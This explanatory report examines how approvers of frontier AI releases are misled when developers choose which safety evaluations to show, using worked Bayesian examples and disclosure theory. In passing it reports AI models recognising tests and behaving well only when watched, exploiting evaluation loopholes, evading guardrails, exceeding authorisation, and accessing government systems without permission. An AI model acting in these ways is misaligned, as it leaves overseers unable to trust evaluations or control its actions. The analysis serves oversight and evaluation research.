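# Approving frontier AI releases when the developer withholds safety evaluations

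## Who approves a frontier AI release and what they are shown

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Before a release, the developer's staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether safeguards can stop it. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards and decisions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that all of them provide for some internal or external oversight. So somebody who did not build the model often reviews its release. In this report, an approver is a board, board committee, regulator or advisory body that has to agree to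 a release. Its sign-off is the recorded decision to allow the release, or not to object to it, which may or may not bind the developer.

A director on a board's safety committee might receive a six-page memo two days before a launch. One line reads, "Cyber evaluations complete; model did not cross the threshold." The director cannot tell how many cyber tests the developer ran, how many attempts the model had at each, or whether the tested version is the one that will ship. Even if the line is accurate, the team may not have reported another test that came out differently.

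### From the test run to the memo

This example uses invented figures to trace one test result up to the people who approve a release. Suppose the cyber test consists of 40 break-in exercises on simulated networks, and the model attempts each one ten times. This produces 400 transcripts, each a complete record of the instructions, the available tools, every command the model issued and the grader's mark. The model succeeds 36 times, three times in each of 12 exercises. The developer has decided beforehand that a score of 20 per cent would be a warning sign.

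When the evaluation team writes its report from the transcripts, it can accurately state the success rate in two ways. The model succeeded in 36 of 400 attempts, or 9 per cent, and it solved 12 of 40 exercises at least once in ten tries, or 30 per cent. The second figure matters more to an attacker who can easily retry. Even a report that gives both figures omits most of what the transcripts contain, including attempts that failed at the last step, grading errors, and runs in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested. The figures also don't show whether the model exploited loopholes in the evaluation. These omissions matter more than they used to, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit such loopholes, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed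 before release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) documents one company's procedure for the steps that follow. Staff compile the results of automated tests into a Capabilities Report, along with any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to read them, and these staff judge what is noteworthy. It also matters who they are and whom they report to, which can change between releases. For example, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had distributed its preparedness team's work among other teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team.

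The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. In the invented case, it compares 9 per cent with 20 per cent and finds that the model has not crossed the threshold. That finding omits the margin, the dispute over the method and the 30 per cent figure. Disagreement may also be left out, because the framework provides for a record of the group's decision and reasoning but does not require dissenting views to accompany it.

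The next step is to write a paper for the approver. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision to launch and accepts any remaining risk. A paper for the board's committee is therefore likely to explain a decision that management has already made. Papers written at this stage tend to leave out the options of delaying or restricting the release, and the reasons people gave for them.

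The public system card, a document that summarises a model's tests and safeguards, comes out with the release. It may well contain more numbers than the director's memo did, since researchers read it closely. But OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety, and if the developer cancels the release there may be no card. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. Jain added that it did better than its predecessors on "laziness", and that there is a trade-off between the two qualities. The quoted remarks contain no failure rate, pass mark or description of the tests, so a reader could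 not have checked the decision, even though it was a cautious one.

Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, traces a similar movement through several developers' documents and calls the stage just before publication "selective disclosure". Selection need not be dishonest, since nobody on a board can read 400 transcripts for each of several dozen tests and somebody has to condense them. But each round of condensing removes material that the next reader would need to check the result.

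### Four kinds of approver

How much this loss matters depends partly on what the approver could do with the missing material. Some approvers can block a release. OpenAI's board, for example, may reverse a launch decision after review by its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). According to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), the SSC also has a role in requiring risk mitigations. A power to reverse a decision is a little different from a requirement of prior consent. NVIDIA's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, comes closer to requiring prior consent, because an independent committee has to approve the risk assessment at the highest of the framework's five risk scores.

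Other approvers only give advice or receive notice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which can reject them or decide without the group.

Some public bodies receive reports but do not approve releases. The European Union's AI Office receives the Model Report, which sets out a developer's assessment and mitigation of a model's risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company prepares its own. Developers do not need the office's permission to release a model, so the office's silence does not mean approval, though people may easily think it does.

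Finally, a public body may review models under a formally voluntary arrangement. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* notes that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluates frontier systems this way. Its view of a release therefore does not bind the developer. In practice, a company that depends on a government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a request for access or ignore an objection. The strength of this pressure probably varies a good deal between governments.

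These differences concern formal authority, the right to decide. Real authority, or actual influence over the decision, depends on who has the information. A board with a veto will mostly ratify what management proposes if it has seen only the six-page memo, while an institute that has tested the model itself may well change the terms of the launch without any legal powers. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a government body needs information security, technical competence, governance capacity and independence to make use of safety reports. They include legal authority only as a part of governance capacity. A similar test seems reasonable for a board, and part-time directors may find technical competence the hardest part to meet.

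### Evaluations the approver does not see

A withheld evaluation is a result, a test or a condition of testing that the developer has and the approver does not, even if nobody kept it back on purpose. The term covers several situations that call for different responses.

If the developer never ran a test, it has no result to withhold, but the approver may not know that the test wasn't run. OpenAI gives two examples, with its reasons. It is still at an early stage in assessing harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model for influence operations, and thinks that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing beforehand. It also holds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. An approver who is given these reasons can dispute them, while one who has only a memo that doesn't mention manipulation might assume there was nothing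 to report.

The developer may have run a test and not reported it. For example, the team may have tried three versions of an exercise and reported only one, or tested several checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and given figures only for the last. This is probably the hardest case to detect, because the memo looks the same as it would if the other tests had never been run.

Approvers may see a test result without the conditions under which it was produced. OpenAI aims to test with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps) and a variant of the model that almost never refuses. Each of these can change the score. For example, a model that refuses a task scores zero on it even if it is able to do it. Even with these measures, OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do, and a memo that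 gives only a percentage omits that qualification. Approvers also can't assume that every developer tests this thoroughly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in only seven of the twelve policies.

A result may also reach an approver after the sign-off, when it can at best support a correction. KBC gives an example, though it involves incidents rather than tests. In June 2026 OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites and systems without authorisation, and the public learned of it only in late September. GPT-6 Astra came out in between, so anyone who formed a view of that release from public information did so without knowing about the incidents. The example doesn't show when OpenAI's own board learned of them.

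Redaction, the remaining case, is in one respect the least harmful. The approver can see that a paragraph has been blacked out and ask for it, but can't tell from a summary that the paragraph was left out.

Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, divide the ground in another way. They draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries and sort practices by what a firm does with information:

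- Information generation: the firm influences what research takes place and how.
- Information visibility: it controls what people inside and outside the firm get to see.
- Perceived information credibility: it shapes how others interpret and trust evidence of risk.
- Information acknowledgment: it avoids or limits recognition of a risk.

The two schemes overlap without matching. A test that never took place falls under generation. Unreported, late and redacted results fall under visibility. A score without its conditions is partly a matter of visibility and partly one of credibility, because the number looks firmer than it is. Acknowledgment has no counterpart among the gaps in a file. A developer could hand over every transcript and still decline to call what they contain a risk, in which case the approver has a complete file and a misleading conclusion on top of it. (OpenAI describes the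 opposite practice, in which it has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.)

Ezell and Bucknall usefully include visibility inside the firm, so their analysis covers directors as well as regulators. Their seven groups of remedies also go beyond forcing firms to disclose documents. Mandatory experimentation would address tests that were never run, and limits on confidentiality would address redaction. Wider legal privileges, another of the seven, would give some information more protection, presumably so that firms have less reason to avoid producing it. The historical patterns show an approver where to look, but they do not establish that a particular AI developer has behaved in the same way.

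### What makes information material

Approvers don't need all the information, only what is material, meaning that it could reasonably change their decision or the conditions attached to it. One test is whether a sensible approver who had seen the missing item might have refused, waited, or asked for a restriction, even if that was unlikely. In the invented example, the 30 per cent figure is plainly material because it lies on the other side of the warning line from the 9 per cent. A grading error that moves the average from 9 to 8.5 per cent is not material unless it points to a fault in the grader that affects other tests.

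Materiality also depends on what the approver has to decide. A weakness in the filters that screen a model's answers matters a great deal if those filters are the main argument for release, and much less if the model will go to a small group of known testers. A fixed list of documents will therefore never be quite enough, though it is a sensible place to start. The list in Kolt and colleagues includes the results of internal and external evaluations, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and the circumstances in which a developer's own review procedures failed or were not used. A memo about a model's test scores could easily omit the last of these.

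OpenAI's documents contain two standards that come close to materiality. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". This is narrower than materiality. If management saw the 30 per cent figure, discounted it and launched, the figure was not decisive, even though it might have led a different decision-maker to stop. The test in the *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI will update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined", for instance through further training, new uses or a serious incident. In both cases the developer applies the standard. An approver can hardly judge the materiality of something it does not know exists, which is a good reason to settle the categories in advance.

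After an accident, almost any withheld item looks material to someone reviewing the approval. The fair standard is what the item would have meant to the approver at the time of the decision, and applying it requires a record of what the developer knew then. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that unless development practices are visible, even well-documented problems after release may not lead to accountability.

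### Good reasons for a gap

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Details of a biological weapons evaluation can be dangerous, and an account of how a safeguard fails is useful to anyone trying to defeat it. Training methods are valuable trade secrets. An unchecked result may come from a broken grader and cause needless alarm.

These reasons for withholding information are stronger for some approvers than for others. Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to keep training methods out of a system card, but a weak reason to keep them from the company's own directors, who already handle its confidential business. Hazardous content is a reason to choose carefully who sees it and where. Kolt and colleagues take roughly this approach to sensitive information. They would send details of development and deployment only to government, but would also share information on risks and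 mitigations with other developers and independent experts. Unfinished analysis justifies labeling a result "preliminary", and perhaps a short delay, but it does not seem to justify a memo that describes the testing as complete.

A material item missing from the approver's file is a problem whatever the reason for its absence. The gap does not by itself show concealment, since someone may have thought the item minor, cut it for length, or assumed that the committee had already seen it.

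### What the International AI Safety Report found

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, lists information asymmetry among four broad obstacles to managing AI risk. Bengio and colleagues write that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, but withhold much of this information. They accept that companies have legitimate reasons not to disclose training data, including intellectual property, competition and security, but add that nondisclosure can also conceal problematic practices. Both points seem to apply to evaluations too.

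Outsiders cannot easily get the missing information by repeating the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks. There are few external checks on whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and no standardised audits. The report addresses policymakers and makes no recommendations, so applying it to company boards is an inference, but a board that relies on management's summaries is in a similar position.

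The report distinguishes this problem from gaps in scientific understanding, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the asymmetry would remain even if the science were settled. Full disclosure would not remove an approver's uncertainty either, because tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. Approving a release on good information therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome. More generally, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) argues that reliable information is far from sufficient for good governance, but "close to a necessary condition". Several jurisdictions have since introduced transparency and incident-reporting rules that may reduce the asymmetry, though in early 2026 the report judged them too recent to say how useful they would be.

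## What an approval proves when the developer chooses the evidence

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which sets out an economic theory of organisations. The paper describes a principal, such as a board, who has the right to decide, and an agent, such as the board's management, who looks into the options and recommends one. The principal can always overrule the agent. But if she doesn't know what the options are worth, she will usually accept his recommendation, because she might pick something worse herself. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

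### When it makes sense to defer

Suppose the principal gains an amount B from the option that suits her best. From the option that suits the agent best she can expect only a share of this, α, which lies between 0 and 1. She learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the agent learns enough to make a recommendation with probability e. Before she pays the cost of investigating, her expected gain is

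E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The part before the plus sign is what she gains by choosing for herself, and the rest is what she gains by ratifying.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that management is always well informed (e = 1) and the board manages to inform itself one time in ten (E = 0.1). If their aims are close (α = 0.8), the board gets 82 per cent of its best possible result, nearly all of it by ratifying. If α is only 0.3, it gets 37 per cent. An uninformed board should still ratify, since a small gain is better than none, but it has far more to gain from becoming informed.

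Management and the approver sometimes want the same thing. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, a board that deferred to management would have made the cautious decision. It is hard to say how often this happens. CBS News noted that the decision followed months of reports about AI agents evading human guardrails, so management had unusually strong reasons for care.

This argument for deferring also relies on the basic model's assumption that the agent's favourite option never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. That assumption fits AI releases badly, because a dangerous release could be worse than no release. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the options would harm the principal, she can refuse everything until the agent shows her information that rules that option out. An approver who fears serious harm can do the same without knowing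 as much as the developer.

The footnote's solution requires "hard" information, which the principal can verify. The line "model did not cross the threshold" in the director's memo is soft, because the director has to take it on trust. Transcripts that a technical adviser can regrade are much harder information.

Lack of time also weakens the approver. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal facing an urgent decision investigates less and approves more, and that one who oversees too many activities loses effective control of them. They also suggest, though they don't model it formally, that an agent might delay a proposal the principal would dislike, in which case a late proposal deserves extra attention. Many board papers are late for ordinary reasons, but a memo that arrives two days before a launch still leaves the board less time to investigate and makes it more likely to approve.

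### One pass from five tests

How much a passed test should change an approver's view of a model depends on how the result reached the approver. A worked example with invented figures can show this.

In this example, a model is unsafe if it would cause serious harm when released on the proposed terms. Before seeing any tests, the approver thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer's model is unsafe. Each test flags an unsafe model 60 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. An unsafe model therefore passes a given test 40 per cent of the time, and a safe one passes 90 per cent of the time.

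Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is unsafe once it has passed. It divides the probability of "unsafe and passed" by the probability of "passed". If the developer ran one test, once, and would have reported the result either way, the calculation is

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 10 per cent

So one honest pass halves the risk.

Now suppose that the developer ran five tests and shows the approver one pass. An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 0.078, which means that 92.2 per cent of unsafe models have at least one pass to show. Practically every safe model does as well. The calculation becomes

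(0.2 × 0.922) ÷ (0.2 × 0.922 + 0.8 × 1.000) = 18.7 per cent

The approver has learned almost nothing, since it began at 20 per cent.

If the developer shows all five results and all are passes, the evidence of safety is very strong. An unsafe model passes all five evaluations with probability 0.4⁵, about 0.010, and a safe one with probability 0.9⁵, about 0.590. The risk that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.4 per cent.

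The figure of 18.7 per cent is an average over very different situations, which the approver could tell apart if it saw the other four results:

| Passes out of five | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 1 | 99% |

A developer with any of these records can truthfully report that the model passed a test. An approver willing to accept a risk of up to 12 per cent should approve the model if the pass came from the only test run, but refuse if the developer picked the pass from the results of five tests.

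All of this assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether a model is safe, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of another. Real tests often share tools, graders and blind spots. Suppose that one unsafe model in five recognises when it is being tested and always behaves well, while each test catches the other unsafe models 75 per cent of the time. A single test still flags 60 per cent of unsafe models, as before. But after a model passes all five tests, the risk that it is unsafe is now 7.8 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent. More tests of the same kind won't help much, because the models that recognise tests will pass those too.

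Correlation also makes selection less harmful. In this version, one pass picked from five tests leaves a risk of 16.8 per cent, slightly below the earlier 18.7. If the five tests were exact copies, the risk would be 10 per cent whether the approver saw one pass or all five. An approver therefore needs to know how different the tests were as well as how many were run.

### Selection in practice

AI developers have selected their best results in at least one well-documented setting. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Simulations and an experiment on the site showed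 that picking the best of several scores raises a developer's ranking. The paper also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

This evidence comes from a capability ranking, where developers compete for attention, and it doesn't show that anyone has selected safety results in the same way. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. But the evidence shows that running many versions and reporting one is practical, and that outsiders may not notice for some time.

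Selected evidence can also include failures. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) concludes that a sender does best, roughly, by choosing a claim and showing a large body of data with the mix of results expected if the claim were true. In the worked example, a developer might run twenty tests and report only four passes and one failure. An approver who took this for the whole record would put the risk at 5.5 per cent and might be reassured that the developer had disclosed a failure. Yet an unsafe model would pass about eight of the twenty tests on average, more than enough to produce the same report.

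Selection can help the approver. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random score with the highest score from a larger batch. The highest score is more informative if the random error in the scores follows a normal distribution, because the best scores then bunch together. An evaluator who raises the pass mark to allow for the selection can therefore separate good candidates from bad ones more accurately than with a random score. The highest score is less informative if the error follows an exponential distribution, which produces large flukes more often.

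Selected evidence is therefore not always worse, but the approver has to know the batch size to set the new pass mark. It also needs a graded score, since it can't require a higher mark when the only possible marks are pass and fail.

### When nobody knows how many tests there were

In the worked example, the approver knew how many tests the developer had run, but it often doesn't. Suppose it thinks the developer is equally likely to have run one test or five, and would show a pass if it got at least one. The risk after seeing one pass is then 14.8 per cent. This hurts an honest developer that ran only one test, because the approver would put the risk at 10 per cent if it knew that. With the limit at 12 per cent, the approver will refuse a model it would have accepted if it had known the number of tests.

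Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) analyse the general form of this problem in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. In their model, a sender runs one public experiment, may then run more in private, and chooses which of the private results to show. The receiver does not know how many private experiments the sender can run.

One of their examples translates easily to a release decision. The approver refuses if the chance that the model is safe is below one third, allows a full release if it is above two thirds, and allows a restricted release in between. The public test leaves the chance at one half, which is enough for a restricted release. The developer could then run a decisive test in private. If the test proves the model safe, the developer shows the result and gets a full release; if not, it says nothing and keeps the restricted one. An approver who understands this temptation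 will suspect that a developer who shows no second result is hiding a bad one, and will trust the developer less even if it never ran a second test.

Dai and colleagues prove that a sender who could gain from this sort of selection does worse than it would if it could commit to running no more experiments, provided the receiver is uncertain enough about the number of private experiments. The problem disappears if the receiver knows the maximum number, because the sender can run that many experiments, even uninformative ones, and show every result to prove that it has hidden nothing.

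Their real examples come from medicine. After regulators had approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx, the company delayed releasing data from trials that linked it to heart problems. GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers. Approvers are probably even less certain how many tests an AI developer has run. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and time, which limits how many a company can run unnoticed. An AI developer can often repeat an automated evaluation overnight with different settings, so an approver has little basis for guessing the most tests it could have run. This gives an honest developer a selfish reason to make the number of tests easy to verify.

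### When the developer designs the test

Suppose the developer runs one test, describes it fully and reports the result truthfully. It can still influence the decision a great deal by choosing which test to run.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants to reach the correct verdict. The law requires the prosecutor to report whatever he finds, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation. The same analysis applies to a developer that wants a release and an approver that wants to allow only safe models.

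Take 100 models, of which 30 are safe. The approver can't tell which, and will approve a model if it is at least 50 per cent confident that the model is safe. Without a test it would refuse all of them. With a perfect test it would approve the 30 safe ones. The developer can do better with a test that every safe model passes and that an unsafe model passes with probability 3/7. All 30 safe models pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Among the 60 that pass, exactly half are safe, so the approver's confidence reaches 50 per cent and it approves them all. (In the model, a tie goes to the developer.)

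The developer wins approval for 60 per cent of its models, although only 30 per cent are safe. The approver gains nothing from the test, because it correctly approves 30 models in 100 and correctly refuses 40, and it would also have been right about 70 if it had refused them all. This happens even though the approver knew the test's design, error rates and result, and reasoned correctly from them. A stricter approver would force the developer to use a better test. If it required 80 per cent confidence that a model was safe, no test could win approval more than 37.5 per cent of the time.

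Developers can't tune tests this finely in practice, because they seldom know how often an unsafe model would pass. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that economic results on testing and on principals and agents still need careful application to AI, and that evaluating AI may differ from other kinds of evaluation in important ways. The example is best read as showing the direction of the developer's incentive. A developer that wants to release has no reason to look for a harder test once the approver will accept the present one.

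A test can also be weak without any intent to deceive. If a team saves money by allowing fewer attempts, fewer tools or less time, a dangerous model is more likely to pass. The team also chooses which version of the model to test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely evaluate a model both before and after they add safeguards. Either test can mislead on its own, because a test with the safeguards in place doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got round them, and a test without them doesn't show how well they work.

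A promise to share results therefore solves only part of the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy at the time 90 per cent for sharing evaluation results. Anthropic had promised to share them with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the company's directors. The policy scored 50 per cent on replication, because it did not require third parties to repeat the tests. Under such a policy, a director could receive every result and still depend on the company's choice of what to measure. Some developers have begun to share that choice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026. Under one of them, Apollo Research will run its own tests of whether models could covertly work against their developer.

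### Is a poorly informed sign-off better than none?

One could accept all of this and still want the board to sign. A sign-off makes the board responsible for the release and leaves a record of what management told it, so a false statement is much easier to prove later. Having to write a paper for the board may also lead staff to notice a gap in the testing, or to drop a weak proposal before anyone sees it. Even if the board rarely uses its veto, it can still do so when something goes badly wrong.

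Aghion and Tirole offer some support for keeping a veto in reserve. In one arrangement they describe, the agent may go ahead without prior approval, and the principal evaluates the project afterwards. She can stop it at some loss to herself, so she does this only when the loss from continuing is large, which leaves the agent free to act in ordinary cases. This could suit a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can withdraw it. It suits a model with downloadable weights much less well, because nobody can recall the copies.

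They also give a reason to doubt that the veto will get the approver the information it needs. In their model, an agent may have early information that would help the principal investigate. He shares it if he expects to gain more from a well-informed principal than from getting his own way. When their aims are far apart, he withholds it, and he would share more if the principal could not overrule him. So a veto may reduce communication when the approver most needs it. Requiring the agent to hand over specified evidence avoids some of this difficulty, because he doesn't get to choose whether to share it.

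The argument from responsibility is also weaker than it looks. Holding people responsible does the most good when they could have prevented the harm. Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among legal scholars that liability should take account of real authority. On this view, directors who oversee fewer activities should bear more liability because they can know more about each one. If a committee approves a release based on a six-page memo, the people who knew about the other tests may be able to cite that approval in their own defence.

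The most serious harm is to users, customers and officials, who hear that a committee approved the release but not what evidence it saw. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, for example, describes protections at each stage of a model's life, from sandboxes during research to alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards against misuse. A reader who knows that the SSC can review a launch could easily assume that it has examined the evidence behind each protection, but the power to review a launch doesn't establish that.

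In the worked example, if the committee approved after seeing one pass that the developer picked from five results, the risk is 18.7 per cent. A customer who assumes that the committee saw five clean results will put the risk at 0.4 per cent, too low by a factor of more than forty.

Later reviewers can make a subtler error by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a regulator sees one honest pass, which brings the risk to 10 per cent, and then learns that the board approved the model. If the regulator treats the approval as a second independent pass, it will put the risk at 4.7 per cent. But if the board relied on the same test, its approval added no evidence and the risk is still 10 per cent. The error grows with each additional body that signs partly because the previous one did.

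A poorly informed sign-off seems worth having as an internal discipline, provided that nobody presents it as evidence of safety. Most of its benefits come from the paper and the record, and would remain if the minutes recorded only that the committee "received management's summary and did not object". Calling it an approval causes most of the harm. The narrower wording has little downside, though management may resist it, since the reassuring word "approval" is part of what it wants from the committee.

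### A short test for an informed approval

An approval is informed if the approver could answer yes to each of these questions when it made the decision:

1. Did it know how many tests of the risk the developer had run, how far they overlapped, and what all of them found?
2. Did it know roughly how often an unsafe model would pass those tests, and have the chance to ask for a better one?
3. Could it, or somebody it trusted who did not report to management, verify the results that mattered most?
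4. Was there a result that would have led it to refuse, wait or restrict the release, and did it have the time and the power to do so?

The approver should ask both questions separately for each serious risk, because it may be well informed about cyber attacks and know very little about manipulation. If the developer had a good reason to withhold a result, the approval can still be informed, provided the approver knew the result existed, understood what kind of information was missing, and allowed for that in its decision. The answer to the second question will often be an estimate with a wide range. It is still worth asking for, because if the developer can't offer any estimate, the approver can't tell how much the pass proves.

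The director with the six-page memo fails the first question. The approver in the Kamenica and Gentzkow example knows the error rate but cannot ask for a better test, so it fails the second.

None of the questions is about how the release turned out. An uninformed approval is still uninformed if the model does no harm, and even an approver who saw five independent passes out of five would be wrong about one time in 230.

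## Finding out which evaluations exist

Before asking for results, an approver should ask for a list of the safety tests that the developer has planned or run. Otherwise, the developer can answer truthfully with only the results it prefers, and one passing result chosen from five tests proves very little. With a list, the approver can ask for a particular result by name and will notice if it doesn't arrive. A list is also easier to share than results, because an entry can record that a biological weapons test took place on a certain date without describing the test. Most of the good reasons for withholding results therefore don't apply to the list.

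Economic theory gives another reason for this order. An approver who knows a result exists can often obtain it without the power to compel the developer.

### Why silence can lead to disclosure

Suppose every developer has one test result, a safety score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest. The scores are spread evenly over that range. A developer may show its score or withhold it, but can't falsify it.

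An approver who hears nothing might begin by assuming an average score of 0.5. Every developer with a score above 0.5 then gains by showing it. Only developers below 0.5 stay silent, and their average is 0.25. Once the approver realises this, developers between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by showing their scores too, and the average for the rest falls to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from disclosure.

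*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses selective disclosure in a general form, and Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year. Milgrom's main example is a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about his product, but Milgrom also had regulated firms and their regulators in mind. The salesman can be vague as long as he is truthful. If the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

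A director could read the six-page memo the same way. The line "model did not cross the threshold" is true of any score below 20 per cent, so a sceptical director would assume the score was just under 20. A team whose model scored 9 per cent would then have a good reason to report the score.

Unravelling depends on several assumptions:

- The approver knows that the developer has a result.
- The developer can't lie about the result without the approver finding out.
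- Disclosure costs the developer little.
- Both sides agree on which results are bad.
- The approver draws the sceptical conclusion and can make silence costly, for example by refusing the release.

The last assumption fits a board with a veto better than a body that only receives notice. The assumption about cost need not hold exactly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that a cost prevents unravelling only if it outweighs what the sender gains from disclosure. Writing up a test costs little compared with delaying a launch, so the expense is a weak excuse for not disclosing it.

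Old evidence may be an exception. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies senders who alone know the age of an otherwise exact observation. A small difference in age matters less as observations get older, so in the model any cost of certifying the date prevents full disclosure. Only senders with fresh observations certify the date. An approver might therefore treat an undated test as an old one.

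### When the approver doesn't know whether a result exists

The assumption most likely to fail in a release decision is that the approver knows the developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed how unravelling can stop when this assumption fails. An approver who hears nothing can't tell whether the developer has a bad result or no result, so a developer with a bad result can pass for one with none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unravelling also fails in several later models when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender (here, the developer) can't prove that it has no more.

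The same even spread of scores shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that the developer has a result. It shows any score above a cut-off, t, and hides any score below it. The silent developers then fall into two groups. Those without a result make up a share 1 − q of all developers, and their models would score 0.5 on average. Those hiding a result make up a share q × t, and their average score is t/2. At the cut-off a developer is indifferent between showing its score and staying silent, so the approver's estimate after silence must equal t:

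((1 − q) × ½ + q × t × t/2) ÷ ((1 − q) + q × t) = t

Solving this for t gives

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) ÷ q

| Chance that the developer has a result (q) | It hides scores below (t) | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | Nobody gains by hiding |

If the approver puts the probability that a result exists, q, at 0.5, a developer with a disastrous score of 0.05 can stay silent and the approver will estimate its score at 0.41. The cut-off below which developers stay silent falls as q rises, but slowly at first. Even an approver who is 99 per cent sure that a result exists will miss scores in the bottom 9 per cent of the range, which are the ones it most needs to see. Removing the remaining doubt is therefore worth considerable effort.

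When the approver is certain which tests the developer ran (q = 1), the developer discloses everything, although nobody has ordered it to. Such certainty can therefore achieve much of what compulsion would. This matters most to approvers without legal powers, such as UK AISI under its voluntary arrangements. They may learn more by establishing exactly which tests took place than by asking for "all relevant results".

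The model has only one possible result, while a real file may contain dozens. An approver can be certain that the developer has run some cyber tests without knowing whether it ran a particular one. The approver needs to be certain about each test, so the list needs a separate entry for each.

### The missing antidepressant trials

Drug regulation provides unusually clear evidence of the value of a complete list of trials, because the regulator had one and doctors did not. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. The company states its methods in advance and later submits the results from those methods, along with raw data that FDA statisticians reanalyse.

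Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's reviews to check what medical journals had published about antidepressant trials. They identified 74 placebo-controlled trials, with 12,564 patients in total, of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. For the older drugs, they used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They searched databases and reference lists for a journal article on each trial, then asked the manufacturer, by certified letter if necessary. They then compared the FDA's judgment on each trial's planned main outcome with the result that the article presented most prominently.

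| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

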